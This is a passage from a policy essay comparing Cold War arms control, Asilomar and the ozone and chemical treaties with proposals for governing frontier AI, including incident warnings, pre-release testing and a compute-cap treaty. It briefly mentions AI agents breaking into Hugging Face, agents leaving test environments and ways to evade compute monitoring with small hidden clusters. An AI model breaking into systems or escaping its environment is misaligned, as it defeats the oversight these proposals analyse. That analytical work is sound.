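*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That was part of the reason, but even a government willing to give up some sovereignty could have objected to going first. Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would not have saved the plan, since by mid-1946 the Americans too were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The scientists had written most of the proposal but had no say in who presented it, and Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared.

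Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post on lessons for AI, suggests that partial and targeted measures may be far more feasible than giving one body a monopoly over a dangerous technology. The scientists' next big campaign, to ban nuclear tests, supports this.

### The test ban

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before he died. Its 11 signatories, most of them Nobel laureates, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and asked scientists from both blocs to meet. Twenty-two people met in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and the meetings became a regular series under that name. Skobel'tsyn was one of the three Soviet participants. Scientists attended as individuals and could discuss ideas that no diplomat was ready to propose, although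 the Soviet members needed their government's permission to go.

Governments soon gave scientists an official role as well. In the summer of 1958, experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could test a bomb in secret. A test in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect, but an underground test produces tremors like those of a small earthquake. The experts agreed that about 180 monitoring posts could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would visit the sites of tremors that the instruments could not identify. That autumn the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened treaty talks and stopped testing.

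The technical agreement soon collapsed. American underground tests in October 1958 produced weaker signals than the Geneva experts had assumed, which meant that more earthquakes would look like bombs on the instruments. American physicists then calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large cavity. Soviet officials suspected that opponents of a ban had gone looking for these problems. The problems were real, although some American physicists, such as Edward Teller, did oppose a ban.

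The dispute narrowed to the number of on-site inspections each year. The Americans first asked for about 20 and by early 1963 would have settled for seven. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, considered inspection a cover for spying, but in December 1962 he offered two or three. Conversations between Soviet and American officials and scientists seem to have led him to believe that President John F. Kennedy would accept that number. When Kennedy did not, Khrushchev felt deceived. Informal contact probably did more harm than good here.

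In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could monitor from outside one another's territory. By leaving out underground tests, they avoided the need for inspectors. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the arms race, and both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

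Seismologists returned to the problem of detecting underground nuclear tests in 1986, when the Reagan administration maintained that nobody could verify a complete test ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's test site. By July, American seismologists were taking measurements about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan. Their results supported the view that nearby instruments could detect very small explosions. Their presence also weakened the belief that the Soviet Union would never allow American monitoring equipment so close.

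The Soviet Union had suspended its tests at the time, so the stations did not show that monitoring would catch a government determined to cheat. But in 1988 the US and Soviet governments themselves measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996, after the Cold War had ended, but it has never come into force.

### How much the scientists changed

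The political scientist Emanuel Adler gives scientists much of the credit for nuclear arms control. In a 1992 article he described American physicists and strategists as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and of what to do about it. Around 1960 they developed the idea that enemies could keep competing while cooperating to make a nuclear attack less tempting. Some joined or advised Kennedy's administration, and Soviet scientists heard the idea at Pugwash and similar meetings.

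Adler thinks this helped produce the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Soviet leaders at first saw nothing wrong with defending their cities, while many American scientists argued that defences would only push the other side to build more missiles.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista found that the influence of such contacts on Soviet policy depended on the political system. Few people could reach a Soviet leader, but anyone who persuaded him could change policy quickly. Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who helped arrange the seismic stations, advised Mikhail Gorbachev. American scientists could reach officials and members of Congress more easily, but they needed a broad coalition to change policy.

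Other scholars think state interests explain most of this. In 1963 both superpowers wanted to keep China and West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both. Missile defences in 1972 were expensive and unlikely to work. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline pushed Gorbachev to scale back the rivalry. On this view, leaders adopt experts' ideas only when those ideas suit them.

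Interests explain fairly well why Stalin would not give up the bomb and why Gorbachev was open to monitoring, but they explain less well the form the agreements took. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, largely because of limits on what seismologists could promise to detect. Scientists seem to have mattered most when a leader already wanted some restraint and needed a workable version of it.

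### Biologists who paused their own research

Scientists can also restrict their own work without waiting for a government to act. Early in 1939, Szilard asked other physicists not to publish results on chain reactions that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the attempt failed.

Biologists had more success in 1974. They had learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared creating bacteria that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. Eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories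 and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules for the research it funded.

Scientists at Asilomar clearly shaped a government's actions, but under unusually easy conditions. The moratorium lasted less than a year. Only a few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and nobody was yet making much money from it. The biologists also hoped to prevent stricter laws. They left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government, which had signed a treaty against biological weapons, was building a secret programme to make them with the new methods.

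In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural organisms. Nobody had yet made them, and the scientists thought that doing so would take at least a decade. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells themselves, asked researchers not to create the bacteria and funders not to pay for the work unless strong evidence showed that it was safe. No company's revenue depended on mirror bacteria, and useful work on mirror-image drugs could continue.

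### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying too heavily on the nuclear case, which they treat as close to a single observation. Governments, not private companies, controlled early nuclear technology. People had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, but the case for worrying about AI accidents depends more on theory. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, and nobody has identified a similar point for AI.

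Experts will find it harder to reach a shared technical understanding of AI than of nuclear explosions. The experts in Geneva could argue about something measurable, the signal from a five-kiloton explosion, but AI researchers have no comparable measure for loss of control. OpenAI and the outside investigators gave different weight to possible motives for the Hugging Face break-in, even with records of what the agents had written. American and Chinese experts would probably agree more easily on what happened in a particular incident than on the chance of a catastrophe.

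Contacts across blocs may also be riskier for AI researchers than for seismologists, because people at the leading companies know trade secrets that a foreign government would want. The nuclear scientists faced suspicion even when they passed on no secrets. In 1948 the US Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard for publishing an open letter to Stalin. University researchers can speak more freely, but they usually know less about the most advanced systems.

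Working demonstrations look more promising. Engineers could test chip monitoring before any government agreed to use it, much as the seismologists did with their method. But an environmental group could buy seismometers, whereas a realistic test of chip monitoring might need access to a company's data centre and perhaps its models. Critics would also look for ways to evade the monitoring, as American physicists did with the test ban, so its supporters should look for them first.

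The heads of AI companies have better access to presidents than most of the physicists had. Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after their first private meeting and kept him away from policymaking afterwards. But when a chief executive asks for limits, officials may reasonably suspect that the proposed rules would favour the executive's company over its competitors. Employees attract somewhat less suspicion, although many own shares. They also have leverage that the Chicago scientists lacked in 1945, because their companies still need their work. If the staff of only one company refused to continue, though, its rivals could carry on, as Joliot-Curie's group did in 1939.

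## Treaties that depended on industry

A government that wants to limit a commercial technology usually needs companies' production figures, access to their sites and their knowledge of what could replace it. Unlike most of the scientists who campaigned on nuclear weapons, these companies have products to protect. Chemical companies eventually supported limits on substances that destroy the ozone layer, and they accepted inspections under the treaty against chemical weapons. Similar inspections for biological weapons, which American drug companies criticised, never began.

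### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont then had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, while lobbying Congress to delay any regulation.

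American consumers turned against CFC sprays, and the US government then banned most of them, but European governments did not follow. Because of the ban, American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market and were left with too many factories, so CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont had therefore already learned that a purely national rule could hurt its business.

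DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when estimates of ozone loss fell and the Reagan administration showed little interest in regulation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A year later two DuPont scientists reviewed the evidence and concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. One of them, Joe Steed, also thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for an international limit.

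Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In June 1990 governments agreed in London to end production by 2000. Falkner (2005) considers the 1987 agreement only a partial solution and gives more weight to the revisions that followed.

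DuPont's executives said they had simply followed the science. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had made its real choice in 1986, knowing that it could profit. CFCs were earning little by then. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but hardly anyone would buy them while CFCs were legal. A treaty would create the market, and only a few large companies had the skill to supply it. Some observers have suspected that DuPont also wanted to replace products whose patents had expired, but its officials denied this.

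Smith (1998) found that between 1986 and 1988 DuPont lobbied for a quick, binding agreement and then for deeper cuts than governments had planned. *Du Pont*, a hostile account from Greenpeace, maintains that the company campaigned against effective controls even after the signing. On March 4, 1988, DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Both accounts may be partly right. DuPont wanted a treaty, but it also wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, when US regulators wanted ten, and preferred a diluted international agreement to a stricter American law.

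DuPont also misjudged how much it would earn. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for a DuPont product. Congress taxed the windfall profits from the remaining CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

The protocol also gave other countries reasons to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, and later had to ban imports of goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to keep its CFC industry would have had few customers left. Poorer countries objected that industrialised ones had consumed more than 80 percent of CFCs, so the protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and the London agreement added a fund to help pay for the switch. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The governments that met in London refused to make companies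 license their technology, which protected DuPont.

### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans countries from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Some ingredients of those weapons also have ordinary uses, such as an ingredient of mustard gas that goes into ink. Member countries must therefore declare the plants that handle listed chemicals and let international inspectors in. By mid-1999 the inspectors had carried out more than 500 inspections, including 120 at commercial plants.

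The ban itself cost chemical companies almost nothing, because they did not sell chemical weapons. They had to accept paperwork and inspections, but staying outside the treaty could have cost them more. CBW Conventions Bulletin (2007) says negotiators included trade restrictions mainly to penalise countries that refused to join. American rules in the Federal Register (1999) banned trade with non-members in one class of listed chemicals after April 28, 2000. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that failure to ratify could put $600 million a year at risk for the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC*. The industry's global association, ICCA, claims to have given the treaty "full and unconditional support" throughout. By 2023, after 26 years of the treaty, ICCA was making the fairly mild complaint that plants with good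 records faced too many repeat inspections.

Companies worried more about industrial espionage. In 1993 OTA, which advised the US Congress on technology, called the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting trade secrets unavoidable, but concluded that companies could reduce the risk by preparing. The treaty protects secrets mainly through managed access, in which the inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors may see. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also restrict the analysis of a sample to whether a listed chemical is present, so that the inspectors don't learn what else the sample contains. A host that refuses access to something must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

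An AI agreement could borrow that restriction on samples. An inspector may need to know only whether a training run stayed below a limit, which a company could perhaps prove without handing over the model or the training method. Managed access is a weaker precedent for catching a determined cheat, because a host can use the same protections to hide violations. The treaty allows any member to demand a surprise inspection of a suspect site in another country, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and international investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons.

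### The biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, running much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted to the programme only in 1992.

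The United States, Britain and Russia then tried visiting one another's sites. Russian officials kept the Western visitors out of suspicious areas. In February 1994 a Russian team visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana, and the US State Department handled the visit so badly that American drug companies became warier of inspections. The three countries had given up by 1996.

Meanwhile, negotiators in Geneva had started work on a protocol that would add declarations and visits to the treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that inspection rights had to be equal, so the United States could not inspect factories in Russia or Iran without opening its own. In a July 1998 paper quoted in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*, the American drug industry's association, PhRMA, warned that inspections could expose companies' secrets and damage their reputations.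 But PhRMA did not reject every kind of visit, and in a joint paper with FAS it recommended managed access modeled on the chemical treaty, with changes for biology.

On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley rejected the 218-page draft and said that no amendment could save it. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) contrasted biology with chemistry. Only a limited number of plants make the main ingredients of chemical weapons, and they are easy to recognise because those ingredients are toxic and corrosive, so an undeclared plant would look suspicious at once. But the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of sites that could do biological weapons work, and the list kept changing. He expected that countries would declare an almost random selection of their sites and that inspectors would visit a random few of those, mostly in countries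 unlikely to cheat.

The drug companies probably did not determine this outcome. At his press conference that day, Mahley denied that their lobbying had driven the decision. American defence and intelligence officials had their own reason to object, because visits might have exposed secret research on defending against biological weapons. But the companies' demands did weaken the proposed visits, which made the visits easier to dismiss as useless. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have failed even without the American rejection, because some countries had wanted to weaken the treaty from the beginning. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, call the rejection a "huge mistake" and note that more than 50 countries had backed the draft.

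Nine years later, Mahley called the chemical treaty an "albatross" around the neck of the biological talks because so many negotiators had treated it as the model (Dando and Whitby, 2025). People who want to copy an older treaty for AI could make the same mistake.

### Two tests for a dual-use technology

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so civilian uses alone can't explain why some treaties fail. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) proposes two tests. The first is whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If they can't, they need intrusive inspections to catch cheating. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because wider use means inspectors might learn more unrelated secrets. The paper applies both tests to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

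| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several treaties | Warships and aircraft: treaties with limited inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material and chemicals: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no treaties |

They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". The only treaty they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider badly flawed because nobody can verify compliance.

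A technology's place in the table can change. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because the Soviet Union launched its space rockets and its missiles from the same facilities. The Americans wanted to inspect them all, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Limits on anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, became harder to agree on. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks failed.

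Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fail both tests. Inspectors could tell whether a system was military only by examining its code, and AI will be part of so many weapons and products that governments won't let foreigners examine it. They recommend agreeing on what states may do with AI instead of what they may build, though they accept that other countries could then respond only after the damage was done.

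Their evidence covers AI less well than this suggests. They left out technologies that only support weapons, such as microprocessors, partly because states had little to gain from limiting them. AI is often that kind of technology, but the danger of losing control of it could give states a reason to limit it. Their first test also matters less for some agreements than for others. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to recognise military AI, whereas a cap on all very large training runs, whatever their purpose, would require them to tell those runs from other heavy computing. The second test would remain a serious obstacle because data centres hold so many other secrets.

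### Whether AI can be counted and capped

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, rejects arms control for AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, whereas AI is a general capability. The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of their article.) They also expect that China would cheat on a treaty while American courts would make American companies obey it. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and access to cloud computing.

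Nobody can count the uses of a finished model, but supporters of limits argue that an agreement could cover training instead. Companies train the most capable models on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city and have cooling equipment visible in satellite images. In Mahley's terms, frontier training is more like the few recognisable chemical plants, and running a copied model is more like the countless biological laboratories. The comparison would weaken if developers learned to train strong models with far fewer chips or to spread the work across many small sites.

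Dodge and Hochberg's own policy, export controls, also depends on controlling physical inputs. They say that computing time can't be inspected or capped, yet export controls are meant to cap China's, and enforcing them requires tracking the chips. They could answer that denying chips to China doesn't require its consent, but the smuggling and cloud rentals that they cite as proof that a treaty would be evaded are just as much of a problem for export controls. Biopreparat is a strong precedent for their prediction of cheating, but it operated under a treaty without inspectors. The prediction is less convincing for an agreement that would let each side detect violations early enough to respond.

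### How far a few treaties can guide AI policy

People who write about AI tend to pick the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded and the biological protocol because it failed. The two differed in many ways. A handful of companies made most CFCs, substitutes were within reach, and the US government wanted a treaty. The biological talks involved thousands of sites, secret defence research and a US administration that disliked the draft. There are too few cases to tell which difference mattered most. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the ozone agreement needed political will, scientific evidence and commercial incentives together, but one success can't show that all three were necessary.

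Vaynman and Volpe avoid picking convenient examples by covering every technology on their list, but they still had to decide how to classify each one. They put chemicals among the technologies with few uses because chemical weapons have a narrow military role, even though civilian industry uses chemicals widely. If they had given civilian use more weight, the Chemical Weapons Convention would have counted as a successful treaty in the dead zone.

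Competing companies have let foreign inspectors into working factories, and DuPont helped end production of a valuable chemical even though it was the largest producer, so such cooperation is possible. But DuPont had a replacement to sell. A ban on all frontier AI would leave developers without one, so they would have much less reason to support it than DuPont had. A limit on training more powerful models would let them keep selling their existing ones, so their position would be closer to that of the chemical companies that accepted inspections.

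## Proposed agreements and institutions for advanced AI

Few of the proposed agreements on AI would limit training. The proposals range in strictness from having governments warn each other about accidents to putting nearly all of the world's AI chips under foreign inspection.

### Sharing information

The incident channel that the United States and China plan would require very little of either country. Analysts who spoke to VOA in October 2026 differed on what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shut down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably trigger a warning under Triolo's criterion but not Chan's. A low threshold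 would give officials early warnings but also many trivial ones, and under a high threshold they would mostly hear about attacks they had already noticed.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The channel would probably also need its own technical staff, who Triolo suggested could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators.

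A warning channel would require each government to give up some secrecy, because a warning reveals that one of its companies has lost control of something. Nobody could enforce the promise to warn, and the channel would be useless if nobody answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well both sides protected sensitive information.

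The two sides would also need to understand each other's warnings. Liu Chong of CICIR, a Chinese foreign policy and security think tank, has suggested a common vocabulary of risk levels. Agreeing on one could be difficult. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that "loss of control" has many definitions in China, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Levels based on observable events, such as an agent leaving its test environment, would probably be easier to agree on than levels based on each side's judgment of the danger.

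In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues described a more formal way to share knowledge, a Commission on Frontier AI that would resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Members would give up almost nothing. Ho and colleagues worried that governments would politicise the commission's work and that there was too little research on advanced AI to assess. The commission could also be too slow, since the IPCC takes five to seven years to complete each full assessment and AI models go out of date in months.

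The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their latest research on keeping AI under control. It sees some benefit even if only the United States publishes, because Chinese developers could use the methods in models that people download worldwide. It argues that better control techniques give nobody a lasting competitive advantage. This is doubtful for some techniques, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

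### Shared standards

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI in 2026. The body would be American, but he hopes it would lead to shared international standards. It would be modelled on FINRA, a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*, the board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Sam Altman called the plan "thoughtful".

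The body would use regularly updated benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would share each frontier model with the body 30 days before release. It would test the models for cyber and biological dangers and for deceptive behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*. The tests would be voluntary at first, but once they had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that the laboratories could coordinate a slowdown if the tests revealed major risks.

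Companies would give up a month and some control over their release dates. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* asks why China would listen to an American body. A Chinese company that wanted American customers would have a reason to comply, but one that let anyone download its model could ignore the tests. China has instead called for a global AI organisation open to all countries.

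Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models are not at the frontier. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* describes this as a way to avoid the charge that big companies use regulation to hold back small ones. But the big companies would still pay for the body that tests them, which could make it reluctant to fail their models. A larger gap in the plan is that testing before release does not cover models a company only uses internally. OpenAI, for example, never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face break-in.

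Ho and colleagues proposed an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would be international from the start. It would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. They modeled it partly on the UN's civil aviation agency and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. They conceded that the standards might not keep up with advances in AI and that countries might need an incentive to join.

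*International Governance of Civilian AI*, written later in 2023 by Ho's co-author Robert Trager and another group, suggested an incentive for countries to enforce international standards. An international organisation would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether each country's own regulator enforced the standards, and leave that regulator to deal with the companies. Certified countries could ban imports of goods made with the help of AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them specialised chips. Aviation already works partly this way. If a country's aviation regulator falls short of international standards, the US government can stop that country's airlines from adding flights to the United States.

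The import ban would be hard to apply. Customs officers can find the CFCs in a refrigerator, but they can't see whether an engineer used an AI model to design it. The countries in the Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem with goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, and in 1993 they decided that banning such imports was not feasible. The ban on chip sales looks more practical.

Certification would also put less pressure on China and the United States, the countries that matter most, than on smaller countries that want to host data centres. Refusing to certify China or the United States would mean a trade war, and either could start a rival club with easier standards.

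### Slowing down only if a threshold is crossed

Some people who see no need to slow AI today still want governments to be able to slow it later. IFP's version of pacing would take effect only once a company's automated research crossed an agreed threshold. IFP hopes concrete thresholds would help people who disagree about the future to compromise. Someone who thinks AI research can't speed up dramatically would lose little by agreeing to limit such a speedup.

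Governments would give up little at first by joining, since IFP's 23 recommendations are all for preparation. IFP wants measures that target only serious and irreversible harms, barely slow the spread of existing AI and are worth having even if the risks never appear. It also wants them to avoid penalising more cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. Under the recommendations, American and Chinese officials would use their existing dialogue to write guidelines for very rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of checking them. National AI institutes in other countries would do similar work together.

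IFP also wants tighter controls on sales of chips and chipmaking machines, to extend the American lead and give the United States more time and leverage. This is in tension with asking China to cooperate, because Beijing already complains that the controls are meant to hold it back. The controls could still help if China came to want an agreement partly to get them lifted, but IFP does not propose that trade in its recommendations on China.

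Shortly before the talks of September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, urged the American and Chinese governments to define a "genuine security threat" that would require them to take steps to slow AI. It recommended starting with a narrow definition. The phrase "genuine security threat" came from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which had published a post that many people read as China's conditions for the talks. CCTV wanted the two sides to separate real threats from commercial competition, and it wanted the Americans to show that any rules would bind their own companies.

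The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier models from January 2028. Beijing could reasonably consider one state's law a weak guarantee, especially before the audits begin. The think tank's argument about China's interests is more persuasive. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused nationwide chaos would threaten that. The party probably worries less about Chinese laboratories, which it believes it controls, than about an American company rushing to release a model under pressure from investors.

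Neither think tank has settled how to enforce a slowdown. IFP does not say how strong its incentives for companies should be, and the Center for American Progress would leave the details to a working group. A threshold might also trigger a slowdown too late. The companies would know best whether they had crossed it, but they would also have the most to lose by admitting it. If capabilities were improving very quickly by then, governments might have only weeks to debate the evidence.

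### A treaty to stop larger training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty of 15 articles to prevent superintelligence from being built, possibly for decades. It argues that waiting for a threshold is too dangerous because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. It adds that once such a model existed, governments would have to control how people used it, as well as how companies trained new ones. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

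Under the MIRI draft, countries would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which inspectors would monitor. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep selling their existing models, but could not retrain any of them with more than 10^23 FLOP. The cap is strict enough that 50 to 100 models had already passed it by the middle of 2025. DeepSeek's R1, released in January of that year, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

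A cap on compute would not be enough, because the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, someone could build a model as good as R1 within the cap after about 15 months. After three years, a training run within the cap could match one that uses 27 times as much compute today. Governments would therefore also have to ban research on more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. The ban would cover teaching and publishing the forbidden methods.

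Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. These measures might well expose a large secret project, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. If such a group succeeded, the cap on compute could become irrelevant.

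Under the MIRI draft treaty, the United States and China would run an Executive Council where each would have a veto. Other countries could join the council later. The veto matters a good deal in this draft, whereas Acheson thought it hardly mattered in the Baruch Plan. A surprise inspection would need the council's consent, so either country could block an inspection of a suspicious site on its own soil. The other would then have to rely on its spies or act alone.

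The draft lets countries act alone, though they would normally start with sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. That member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards. This is close to the standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict, except that a treaty would regulate the sabotage.

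Countries that never joined could also face attack. The draft's precedents include strikes on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be harder to believe and far more dangerous to carry out.

Scher and colleagues hope to avoid such attacks by making it unattractive for countries to stay out of the agreement. They expect that even if the United States and China both stopped, a company elsewhere would catch up, probably in a couple of years. Countries outside the agreement would therefore get no AI chips or chipmaking machines. This could work for some time, because the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced AI processors. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it does for its nuclear sites.

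A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to remove or disable all its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Few governments would agree to that in advance. A government that had decided to build superintelligence would have little reason to wait a year and give up that hardware first.

### How the draft would apply to a real data centre

Article V of the draft covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, about 6,250 times that number, and has since enlarged it.

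Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working at half their top speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts, and two years to reach the cap of 10^24. On the same assumptions, the original Colossus would reach the first level in less than two minutes and the cap in just under three hours.

The company could keep its chips and leave them in Memphis. Within 120 days, the US government would have to register their location, number, type, connections and any serial numbers it had, then update the register at least every 90 days. Moving any of the chips would require two weeks' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body. A broken chip would count as working until that body certified its destruction.

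Inspectors would then monitor the site continuously under Article VII. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the company would have to switch the chips off. The company could run its existing models for customers, but not train a much larger successor. It could also retrain an existing model using up to 10^23 FLOP, a limit the whole site would reach in about 17 minutes. For any run that needed approval, the company would have to show its code and data to the technical body and get written permission from both the American and the Chinese inspectors in the building. Either country's inspectors could refuse. American inspectors would have the same power over a data centre in China.

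A university department with three servers of eight H100s each would also be over the limit. It would probably have to move the servers to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think groups below 100 could be quite difficult to find. Someone could therefore cheat by using several small groups. Ten hidden groups of 16 H100s could reach the cap in about 73 days if their owners could make them work together efficiently over long distances. This is one reason the draft bans research on how to do that.

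### The case against binding limits

Scott Bessent stated the most familiar objection in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a good argument against pausing alone, but it counts against a treaty only if China would refuse to sign or would get away with cheating.

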